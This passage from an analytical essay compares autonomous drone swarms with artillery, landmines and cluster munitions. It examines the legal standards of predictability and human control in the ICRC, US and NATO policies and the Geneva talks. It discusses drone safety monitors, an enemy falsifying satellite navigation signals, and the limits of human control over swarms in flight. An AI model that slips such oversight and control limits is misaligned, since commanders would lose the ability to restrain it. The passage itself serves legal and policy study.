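| No drone strikes outside the area or after the hour | Bound | A monitor on each drone disarms it, and caught all 3,300 test faults | The monitor knows the drone's true position and the time |
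| Fewer than 6% of missions include a wrongful strike inside the area | Total | Fifty trials without one | The mission resembles the trials |
| No drone hits a crewed aircraft | Bound | Closed airspace, and a monitor that lands any drone close to the edge | Pilots respect the closure, and the wind is within the drones' limits |
| Drones that return unused do not hit one another | One agent | Each has its own height for the journey home | The drones measure their height correctly |

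The evidence supports the claim that at most 6% of missions would include a wrongful strike, but somebody has to decide separately whether that rate is acceptable. If the highest acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the argument fails, and the commander would need much more evidence or a mission with less danger to civilians.

Both bounds depend on the drones knowing where they are. If they all rely on satellite signals, an enemy who falsifies the signals could send them out of the area and into the path of an aircraft at the same time. Engineers can reduce this danger by adding a second navigation method and testing it against false signals.

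The weakest assumption is that the mission resembles the trials. The limit on wrongful strikes depends on this assumption, and the monitor provides no backup for that limit. The enemy can also make the assumption false after the trials. If enemy troops start using the same model of pickup truck as local farmers, the swarm might still destroy 70 vehicles, but the fifty clean trials would no longer indicate how many of those vehicles belong to farmers.

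## How artillery, mines and cluster munitions are judged by their overall effects

Armed forces relied on predictions of weapons' overall effects long before they had drones. A gunner cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, and soldiers who lay a minefield do not know which mine will explode first. Military decisions and treaty rules about these weapons are based partly on figures for many rounds, such as the spread of a gun's shells or the share of bomblets that fail to explode. Some of these figures have proved much more reliable than others.

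### Where a hundred shells land

Shells from one gun land in slightly different places even if the gunner aims them all at the same point, because the wind, the propellant and the shells themselves vary. A common measure of this spread is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the rounds land. Suppose the rounds follow a circular normal distribution, a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, centred on the aim point. The share that lands within a distance r is then

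1 − (1/2)^((r/CEP)²)

If the CEP is 10 metres, 50% of rounds land within 10 metres, 94% within 20 metres and 99.8% within 30 metres. Nobody can say beforehand which rounds will be among the 6 or so in 100 that land more than 20 metres away. Real shells usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it. Gunners therefore often use a separate figure for each direction, but the reasoning is the same.

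Suppose a house stands 40 metres from the aim point. With a CEP of 10 metres, about 1 round in 65,000 lands at least that far away in any direction, compared with 1 in 16 with a CEP of 20 metres. A commander who knows the CEP can therefore decide whether to move the aim point or choose a more accurate weapon, without predicting where any particular shell will land.

Commanders can plan this way because armies have measured the spread in test firings, it stays much the same under similar conditions, and it is centred on a point that a person chose. Artillery rounds can also share a cause of error. If the gunners misjudge the wind and the whole pattern shifts 30 metres east, only about 9 rounds in 100 will land within 20 metres of the aim point, and firing more rounds will not correct the shift. But an observer can usually see where the first rounds land and tell the gunners how to adjust.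 The formula also leaves out rare blunders, such as a wrong coordinate that sends a shell a kilometre off course.

### Permitted failure rates for mines

People choose where to lay a mine, but whoever comes near it determines when it explodes and whom it hurts. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, limits how long some mines may stay dangerous. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. It has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

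The protocol's Technical Annex requires anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft to be designed so that "no more than 10% of activated mines" fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than 1 mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

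If an army scatters 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may therefore remain after a month, but only about one should still work after four months. If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in only 1% of those. Such a low failure rate is more plausible than it may sound, because a flat battery that prevents a mine from destroying itself also prevents it from exploding under someone's foot. This binding legal standard applies to the mines as a group, so nobody has to know which one will still work.

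The figures apply to the design, so a count in one minefield would not show whether the design complies. Even a design that exactly met the limit would leave two or more working mines in about a quarter of minefields of 1,000 mines. Testers could show with 95% confidence that a design meets the limit by leaving about 3,000 mines on a range for 120 days and finding none that still worked. They could lay all 3,000 at once, preferably from many production batches. Testing a swarm for a shared fault to the same standard, however, would take about 3,000 missions.

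Amended Protocol II also distinguishes between recording individual mines and recording a mined area as a whole. When soldiers lay mines by hand, their records must show the exact location of every mine whenever feasible, or of every row if they lay the mines in rows. For scattered mines, the records need only show the corner points of the area and the total number of mines. The US Air Force planners made a similar concession when they accepted a box of airspace for the Perdix drones.

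The limits on failure rates have large gaps. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines are exempt inside fenced, marked areas that soldiers monitor. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with no maximum failure rate. More importantly, a mine that kills a farmer on the third day does not count as a failure under either measure, because the limits restrict only how long mines stay dangerous. In 1997, an overwhelming majority of states judged such restrictions insufficient and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

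Even a very low failure rate can leave many dangerous mines. Norwegian People's Aid's *Landmines* reports that Finland plans to acquire one million anti-personnel mines. If an army laid that many and they only just met the limit, about 1,000 would still work after 120 days.

### Dud rates in tests and in the field

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller munitions called bomblets. Planners can forecast roughly where the bomblets will fall. According to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a French shell with 63 bomblets covered between 10,000 and 18,000 square metres, depending on the range, which the gunners would know. It has proved much harder to forecast how many bomblets will fail to explode and leave duds that can kill people decades later.

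The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) reports that some manufacturers claim dud rates of 2% to 5%, while mine-clearance specialists have often reported 10% to 30%. Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* reports that the Pentagon made a similarly low claim about those shells. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid said a rate of at least 20% was more realistic for the M42 and M46 submunitions, based on its experience of clearing them.

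The most detailed comparison concerns the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism that many people considered the best available. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, surveyed places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, the dud rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

| Weapon | Claimed dud rate | Rate according to clearance specialists |
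|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions in US stockpiles | 2% to 5% | 10% to 30% |
| Shells considered for Ukraine | Below 2.35% | At least 20% |
| M85 | Below 1% | About 10% |

Norway's government paid for the M85 study while leading negotiations for a ban, and one of the study's authors worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which is some reason for caution. But the three results are close together, and the method was conservative because it left out containers that failed to open properly.

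King and colleagues also explain why tests underestimated the failure rate. Testers usually fired onto hard ground, which suits the main fuze, so the self-destruct device rarely had to work. In combat, a larger firing charge could spin the bomblets faster and cause more failures. Some bomblets had also collided or been hit by fragments when a neighbour exploded. This damage could stop a bomblet from arming, which left both its main fuze and its self-destruct device unable to work.

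Suppose the fuze and the self-destruct device each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, only 1% of bomblets become duds. But if 9% of bomblets never arm, the dud rate is at least 9%, however reliable the self-destruct device is. The M85 did have a much lower dud rate than older American bomblets without self-destruct devices, although the study could not establish how much of the difference came from the device.

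A dud rate of 1% would also leave many duds. British forces fired about 100,000 M85 bomblets at Basra in 2003, and Norwegian People's Aid calculates that this would have left at least 1,000 duds at that rate. At the rate found in Lebanon, there would have been about 10,000. The dud rate also leaves out people killed by bomblets that explode as intended. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that cluster munitions are known to have killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, 946 in attacks and 117 through remnants.

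### A standard for each submunition

When states negotiated a ban in 2007 and 2008, some wanted to exempt submunitions that had self-destruct devices or a failure rate below a limit such as 1%. King and colleagues objected that nobody could accurately check whether a weapon met such a limit in combat. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) contains no permitted dud rate. Apart from weapons with certain special purposes, such as releasing smoke or defending against aircraft, it exempts a munition with small explosive submunitions only if it meets all of these conditions:

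- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed "to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Four of the five conditions apply to each submunition. An inspector could check the number and weight of the submunitions by opening one munition, without needing failure rates from wartime use. But a submunition designed to engage a single vehicle could still strike a school bus. The limit on numbers at least caps what Scharre calls damage potential, since one munition can make at most nine wrongful strikes.

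The convention had 124 members in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). The United States, Russia, China and Israel took no part in the negotiations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon instead decided in 2008 that, after 2018, it would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017, it allowed commanders to use less reliable ones in extreme situations.

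The argument that better technology reduces the danger to civilians has since returned. Norwegian People's Aid's *Mapping of cluster munitions with SD* describes several states making this claim about newer designs, and notes that Lithuania left the convention in 2024. A study the organisation commissioned in 2026 found no clear evidence that new technology had solved the basic problems.

Whether the convention covers a swarm may depend on how its user launches it. A missile that releases 100 explosive drones, each weighing less than 20 kilograms, seems to fit the definition of a cluster munition and has far too many drones for the exemption. If the same drones take off from the ground, no munition releases them, so the convention would not apply. It also seems not to apply if a dispenser fixed to an aircraft releases them, because the convention's definition of bomblets from such dispensers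 excludes anything self-propelled. The danger to people below could be the same in all three cases.

### Are swarms more like artillery or mines?

The table compares these weapons with the 100 drones that search a marked area for vehicles.

| | Artillery | Mines | Cluster munitions | The 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the aim point?** | A person | A person chooses the place, and whoever comes near sets off the mine | A person chooses the centre of the pattern | A person marks the area, and the drones choose targets in it |
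| **Is the spread stable?** | Mostly, under known conditions | The places are, but the times and victims vary | The area covered is fairly stable, but the dud rate is not | Only if the mission resembles the trials |
| **Do the items influence one another?** | Hardly | Hardly | Sometimes, through collisions and fragments | Yes, by design |
| **How long does the danger last?** | Seconds, except for duds | Months or years | Seconds, but decades for duds | One hour, except for armed wrecks |

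The argument for judging swarms like artillery rests mainly on consistency. Nobody expects a commander to predict which shell will miss, so it seems unreasonable to demand a forecast for each drone. Independent errors average out among drones as they do among shells, and a commander can limit both kinds of attack to a particular area and time. Drones may even have an advantage over shells, because an operator can recall drones in flight if the radio link works.

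The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they detect a person or object and explode without further human action. It argues that, as with mines, people who use autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. It also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms with emergent behaviour.

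A shell that misses a tank usually lands near it, so a village well away from the aim point is fairly safe. A drone looking for tanks might fly two kilometres and hit a tractor. If it lands within a metre of the tractor, it has an excellent circular error probable (CEP), but CEP does not measure whether it chose the right target. The drone's errors are concentrated around things that resemble tanks, so a tractor anywhere in the search area may be in danger.

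However, the comparison with mines exaggerates how long the danger from the drones lasts. A mine can remain live for years, while the drones stop after an hour if their monitors work. Unlike mines, drones can also pass mistakes to one another, for example when one reports a tractor as a tank.

Whether a swarm is more like artillery or mines depends on its task. If a commander sends 100 drones to the coordinates of a trench, the attack is much like an artillery barrage, even though nobody knows which drone will hit which part of the trench. If the drones search 20 square kilometres for vehicles, their choice of targets is closer to a mine's. A treaty could then set a maximum rate of wrongful strikes, but compliance would probably be as hard to verify as a 1% dud rate for cluster munitions. Tests would also predict that rate less reliably than they predict when a mine's battery will run down,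 because an enemy can change what the drones see, while a battery behaves fairly similarly on a test range and in a war.

### Armed drones left on the ground

A swarm can leave explosives behind, as cluster munitions do. In January 2018, Russian forces shot down seven of 13 explosive drones that attacked two of their bases, and stopped the other six electronically. Homayounnejad (2018), in *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*, warns that larger swarms may provoke stronger defences, which would leave more unexploded drones on old battlefields. Children may mistake small, brightly coloured drones for toy aeroplanes.

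Another CCW agreement, Protocol V, already requires states to clear explosive remnants and record where they used explosive weapons, but qualifications such as "where feasible" weaken most of its duties. Homayounnejad notes that drones with satellite positioning and radios could do much of the recording themselves, which would make it harder for a state to claim that keeping records was impractical. He also suggests requiring self-destruction, self-deactivation, built-in diagnostics and parts that metal detectors can find, based on the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. The ICRC similarly wants self-destruction or self-neutralization, with back-up self-deactivation, for autonomous weapons that a user cannot deactivate in time.

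Suppose 30 of the 100 drones come down with their explosives intact. If they only just meet the standard for scattered mines, three per mission will fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and 100 such missions would leave about three working drones after 120 days. If 10% stay dangerous instead, as with the M85, 100 missions would leave about 300. Tests on undamaged drones would predict the number poorly, because gunfire or a crash could disable the self-destruct device without making the explosives safe.

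## What human-control standards require people to foresee

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions mostly limit the weapons themselves, while standards for human control focus on the people who use a weapon and what they must be able to foresee when they activate it. None of the main standards requires a commander to know where a particular drone will be at a given minute. They differ over whether the commander must foresee a weapon's effects, understand how it functions, or only set limits that it will stay within.

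### What must be predictable, and to whom

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on those whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It set out the legal argument more fully in its October 2025 position paper.

Under the position paper, lawyers who review a weapon before a state adopts it must be able to anticipate how it will operate. Users must be able to predict its effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" before they activate it, and must understand its sensors, the ways it could fail, and its target profile, the pattern of heat, shape or movement that triggers a strike. This is somewhat more than the 2021 wording requires, which covers only effects. Neither requires users to know which target a particular drone will strike. The ICRC thinks users of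 any autonomous weapon lack this knowledge, and it does not want to ban all such weapons.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testing must show that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could cause unintended attacks. Under these rules, a swarm would need technical predictability, limits on the time and area of its attacks, and a low risk of wrongful strikes, though the directive gives no figure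 for that risk.

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include reliability, which means testing a system within well-defined uses, and "governability", which includes being able to detect unintended consequences and switch the system off. They do not mention predictability by name, and they put more weight on noticing and stopping bad behaviour than on forecasting it. That is reasonable for a swarm of 100 drones that searches an area for an hour, but much less so if all the drones attack in the same minute.

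States also disagree about whether human control is a legal requirement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United Kingdom accepted an American point that IHL does not deliberately require it, but replied that control is still essential for complying with IHL because people must be able to make informed judgements about a weapon's use and control its effects. On this view, the foresight people need depends on the legal judgements they must make.

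### The word "predictable" in the Geneva talks

States have found it hard to agree on a standard, as changes to the rolling text show. An earlier draft called on them to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains none of these four adjectives. It prohibits using such weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also calls on states to ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously.

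The chair discussed his changes with observers in an online consultation on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). That month, Human Rights Watch asked for the four words to be restored, arguing that human control is not meaningful without them. They were back in the text by July, when a new draft applied them to the weapons' operation and functioning. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep both these requirements and the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

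Delegates argued about the wording again at the final session, which began on 31 August. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Australia wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL. The UK said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Utrecht University's representative told those who saw no connection with existing law that, although IHL does not name predictability as a requirement, commanders cannot take precautions or judge whether civilian harm would be excessive unless they can foresee an attack's effects.

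By 3 September, the chair's draft had dropped "explainable" and kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the United States preferred to delete the whole paragraph but was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion, saying it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to international humanitarian law. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for learning systems and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably". Pakistan answered that it was not seeking absolute predictability, but that people could anticipate a weapon's effects only if the weapon was predictable.

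The chair left the paragraph for further consultations and the group adopted its report by consensus the next day, so the wording of 3 September is the last that delegates debated in open session. When he presented the report the following week, the chair described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. His remarks, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, do not show whether the report kept the word "predictable".

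According to Jurist, the Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because opponents including the United States and Russia could block one under the consensus rule. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

The choice between "predictable" and "anticipated" may matter less than the delegates' efforts suggest. Utrecht University's representative argued that if a weapon's effects can be anticipated, they are essentially predictable. What has to be predictable matters more. The earlier draft applied the word to effects, while the July draft applied it to the functions that identify, select and engage targets. A predictable selection function could mean that the swarm selects only tanks, or that people know in advance which tank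 each drone will select. Limiting the swarm to tanks is already difficult to guarantee, and requiring a forecast for each drone would rule out most swarms.

| Standard | What people must foresee | Who must foresee it | When | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2025 | Effects, with reasonable certainty, and how the weapon functions | Legal reviewers and users | Before adoption and before activation | The whole weapon, with limits on every strike |
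| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | That the weapon works as anticipated and keeps to its time and area | Testers, commanders and operators | Mostly before fielding | The whole weapon, with bounds |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Performance in defined uses | Developers and users | Throughout the system's life | The whole system |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Effects, well enough to control them | Those responsible for use | Before and during use | The whole weapon, with bounds |

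### Can a commander anticipate a probability distribution?

The ICRC is especially doubtful about swarms. In its position paper, it argues that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, so people can know their performance only as probability distributions "tied to anticipated environmental inputs". It finds it hard to accept that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects. It concludes that such weapons, if based on machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore illegal everywhere.

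This conclusion doesn't follow from the distributions alone. Gunners also know only a distribution of where their shells will land, and commanders use it to decide how far from a house to aim. The ICRC's standard of "a reasonable degree of certainty" also allows some uncertainty. Emergent behaviour can have a predictable result, as when about 100 Kilobots formed the same rectangle ten times. The conclusion about machine learning does not cover every swarm, because a swarm can follow a few fixed rules.

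A better argument for the ICRC's position starts from the phrase about environmental inputs. Let e stand for one kind of surroundings the swarm might meet. The chance of a wrongful strike is then

P(wrongful strike) = Σ P(wrongful strike | e) × P(e)

where the sum covers every kind of surroundings. To use this formula, a commander has to know how the swarm behaves in each kind and how likely each kind is. For artillery, the surroundings that matter are mostly things like wind and temperature, which gunners can measure and whose effects they have tested. For a swarm, they include who is on the road, what those people are driving and what the enemy has done to mislead the drones.

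Suppose trials show a 1% chance of a wrongful strike per mission over an empty valley and a 20% chance when there is farm traffic. The commander thinks there is an 85% chance that the valley is empty, a 10% chance of farm traffic and a 5% chance of something nobody has tested, such as refugees on tractors. The tested cases contribute 0.85 × 1% + 0.10 × 20%, or about 2.9%. The untested case could add between 0 and 5 percentage points. The commander therefore knows only that the chance of a wrongful strike is between 2.9% and 7.9%, and even this range depends on the 5% estimate being correct.

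This argument is persuasive against using a swarm when nobody knows the distribution well enough, or when the distribution includes too high a chance of unlawful strikes. It makes a weaker case that swarms are indiscriminate by nature. The same type of swarm might meet many more surprises over a town than when attacking only warships in a stretch of sea closed to other ships. The ICRC's worry better fits IHL's separate ban on indiscriminate attacks, which depends on the circumstances of each attack. Later in the paper, the ICRC lists only "certain swarm technologies" among the weapons likely to have unpredictable effects, which is easier to defend.

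### Must every possible strike be lawful in advance?

IHL regulates "attacks", which it defines as acts of violence against the adversary. It is unclear whether a swarm that makes 70 strikes carries out one attack or 70, and when an attack begins. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ. On its reading, an autonomous weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, and all of these attacks begin when a human activates the weapon.

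The argument for this reading is that humans must make the legal assessments, and activation is their last chance to do so because the weapon then selects targets without them. Amended Protocol II also provides a precedent by applying several rules about attacks when soldiers lay a mine, even though the mine may explode months later. Under this reading, commanders must ensure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

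This may sound like a demand to forecast each drone, but it is really a demand for bounds. Let S be the set of strikes that the swarm could make and L the set of strikes that would be lawful. The commander has to ensure that

S ⊆ L

which means that every strike in S is also in L. Suppose the area contains 40 enemy tanks, no other vehicles and no civilians. Each of the 100 drones could strike any of the tanks or nothing, so there are 41¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁶¹, ways for the mission to go. If attacking any of the tanks would be lawful, the commander does not need to know which of these will happen.

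Bounds can even make up for an unpredictable total. In the earlier example of the two valleys, the drones copied one another and nobody could forecast how many would go north. If both valleys contain only tanks, the commander can approve the mission anyway. But if one contains a village, the commander has to count strikes there as possible, even if the swarm will probably choose the other valley.

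However, no weapon could meet the ICRC's requirement if it were taken literally, because any drone or shell might malfunction. One delegation argued in the United Nations talks that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". The ICRC seems to accept this, since it asks commanders to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and calls an attack indiscriminate if civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. Some probability must therefore be low enough to accept, but the ICRC does not give one.

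Any such limit would have to apply to the whole mission, which is a problem for a reading that treats each strike as a separate attack. Suppose lawyers accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is wrongful. If a commander launched 1,000 drones that each made one strike at exactly that risk, and their errors were independent, no single attack would exceed the limit, but the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be 63%. A limit for each attack therefore needs to be combined with a limit for the mission or a cap on the number of strikes. The ICRC proposes such a cap, and the December rolling text includes one among its measures.

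The ICRC's other proposed restrictions would also make S smaller or easier to check. Weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These seldom stop being military targets, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Weapons could operate only where there are no civilians, and only for a limited time. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every five hours, the chance that at least one enters is 18% during a one-hour mission and 1.7% during a five-minute mission.

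These restrictions also suit what a drone's safety monitor can enforce. If a commander has established that the area contains no civilians, the monitor only has to keep the drones inside it. The restriction to objects that are military by nature was no longer in the draft by July 2026, and the ICRC asked states to restore it. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to define in advance every way a wounded or surrendering soldier might move.

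### Weighing a whole attack and judging each strike

Under its proportionality rule, IHL also prohibits attacks that commanders expect to cause civilian harm excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. The rule covers incidental harm, such as the death of a civilian who lives beside a legitimate target. It depends on what a commander could foresee before the attack, so a forecast for the whole swarm can be directly relevant.

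Suppose an enemy's air-defence network has ten radars and stops working if it loses at least seven. Destroying one radar achieves little, because the others cover the gap. If a commander sends one drone to each radar, and each drone has an independent 70% chance of destroying its target, the chance of disabling the network is 65%. Sending two drones to each radar raises it to 99%. If each of those 20 strikes also has a 5% chance of killing one person who lives nearby, the expected number of civilian deaths is one. The commander has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive compared with disabling the network, and so needs to forecast both the total harm and the chance of disabling the network.

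Several states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that commanders should assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when strikes work together against a single objective, such as an air-defence system, and when the whole attack has definite limits. Otherwise, the advantage of each strike has to justify the harm from that strike. A swarm that hunts for any military vehicle in 20 square kilometres may have to be judged strike by strike, in which case its commander could not use the value of destroying 70 vehicles to justify killing a family beside one of them.

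The duty to distinguish between civilian and military targets cannot be weighed against military advantage. If an eleventh radar in the area belongs to a civilian airport, disabling the enemy's network cannot justify attacking that radar. On the ICRC's reading, planners also cannot treat mistaken strikes as incidental harm, to be added to the other expected civilian deaths and compared with the advantage, at least when the mistakes are reasonably foreseeable. A commander who attacks expecting civilian radars to trigger some of the strikes is launching an indiscriminate attack, however large the advantage.

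A total can still leave out harm that a proportionality judgement should include. The ICRC includes foreseeable indirect harm, with no fixed limit on when or where it occurs. A commander would therefore have to consider deaths near the radars as well as indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power because a drone hits the cable that supplies both the hospital and the radars.

### Is commanding a swarm like commanding soldiers?

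A commander who sends 100 soldiers into a town cannot predict whom each of them will shoot. The commander knows their orders, their training and perhaps how similar units have behaved, and the law does not require a forecast for each soldier. Requiring one for each drone therefore seems inconsistent. Turkey raised a related objection in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that a literal standard of predictability would require a guarantee that no complex system, "human operator or otherwise", could give.

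The usual reply is that soldiers have legal duties of their own. Before firing, a soldier must consider whether the target is a civilian. Soldiers must also not shoot someone who is surrendering, and must refuse a clearly criminal order. Courts can punish a soldier who violates these duties, and a commander who should have known about crimes but failed to prevent them. The commander's judgement before the operation is therefore only one of many legal judgements. The GGE on LAWS text states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". After a commander activates a swarm, there may be nobody else with a duty to judge whether a particular strike is lawful.

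Someone who cares mainly about results could object that legal duties protect civilians only when soldiers obey them. Frightened or angry soldiers sometimes commit crimes, while drones do not seek revenge. If a swarm made half as many wrongful strikes as a company of soldiers would, the people in the town would be safer, no matter who had the legal duties. This is a serious argument for using such a swarm, but its commander may still need more foresight than an infantry officer.

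The difference is partly that soldiers can learn more after the operation begins. Suppose a bus carries troops when the commander gives the order and schoolchildren forty minutes later. A soldier at the roadside can see the children and hold fire. A drone can do the same only if its designers anticipated the situation well enough for its software to recognise it. Otherwise, the commander has to foresee the change or prevent the drones from attacking buses.

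Scale also matters for the treatment of enemy soldiers. IHL forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could violate this rule, particularly in swarms. One drone might hit an already wounded man, but 100 drones that keep searching for people in the same trench could kill everyone in it, including those who tried to surrender, without any commander ordering it.

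The comparison with soldiers is a good argument against requiring a forecast for each drone, but a poor one for giving a swarm as much freedom as a company of soldiers. Drones choose among targets as soldiers do, but they have no legal responsibility for their choices. The fewer judgements they can make reliably, the more tightly a commander has to limit what they can attack.

### Controlling a swarm in flight

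Commanders could rely less on advance forecasts if someone could correct the swarm during the mission. International humanitarian law already requires them to cancel or pause an attack, where they can, once they realise the target is not military. The ICRC adds that if another weapon would let a person intervene and reduce civilian harm, the law may require the commander to choose that weapon. Before the expert group adopted its report, Turkey said for the record at a UN meeting that it did not think the text required constant direct human control at every phase.

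Maaike Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) examines the obstacles to keeping military swarms under human control. One is the number of drones. An operator who spent one minute on each of 100 drones would need an hour and forty minutes, which is longer than the mission. An operator who approves each of 70 strikes has about 51 seconds per strike if they are spread evenly over an hour, but less than one second if they all come in the same minute. The operator of a large swarm therefore usually has to command it as a group.

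Group commands can also have delayed or unexpected effects. In 2012, Phillip Walker and colleagues described what they called "neglect benevolence": a swarm may do better if its operator waits a while before giving another command. A swarm that is still settling into one formation may respond badly to an order to adopt another. An operator who sees something worrying then has to choose between acting at once and waiting until the swarm will respond more predictably.

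Stopping the whole swarm is simpler, but it could mean giving up dozens of lawful strikes to prevent one wrongful one. An operator who suspects that drone 37 is about to hit a tractor, but can only recall all 100 drones together, might hesitate, especially if friendly troops depend on the attack. Designers could reduce this problem by letting the operator close off a small area or exclude a type of target. The operator could add these bounds during the mission without knowing which drone is about to strike, but would still need a radio link and have to notice the danger in time.

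### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer an account of control that does not make prediction its main test. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when they act from a process that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control over a machine:

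- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and the effects it might have, and understands that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects.

A highly predictable weapon can fail the tracking condition. Suppose one swarm attacks everything in the area with a hot engine. Its commander can predict that it will hit about 70 vehicles, and that it will hit an ambulance if one drives in. Another swarm holds fire when it detects a medical emblem or a crew abandoning its vehicle. The number of vehicles it will hit is harder to predict, because it depends on how many crews run away. But this swarm responds better to the reasons a decent commander would have for sparing people, so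 by the tracking condition it is under better control.

A commander who can predict the cruder swarm can still keep it away from roads that ambulances use. The people and the machine together may then respond to the right reasons, even though the drones alone do not. This works only if the commander knows which roads the ambulances will use and the ambulances do not change route during the mission.

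Checking whether a swarm meets the tracking condition is also hard without making predictions. To find out whether it would respond to a medical emblem, engineers have to test it with emblems that are dirty, half hidden or at an odd angle, and then predict how it would behave in cases they have not tested. Under this account, people therefore need to predict whether the swarm would act differently if there were a good reason to, more than how many vehicles it will destroy.

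The tracing condition directly requires some foresight, since somebody has to understand the system's possible effects. In a large military project, this knowledge may be spread among several people. An engineer might know that the software mistakes metal pipes for guns but not that anyone plans to use the swarm near farms, while the commander knows about the farms but is unaware of the software's error. Neither could then foresee a strike on a farmer whose vehicle has a pipe on its roof, even if both were competent and the swarm's average results were excellent.
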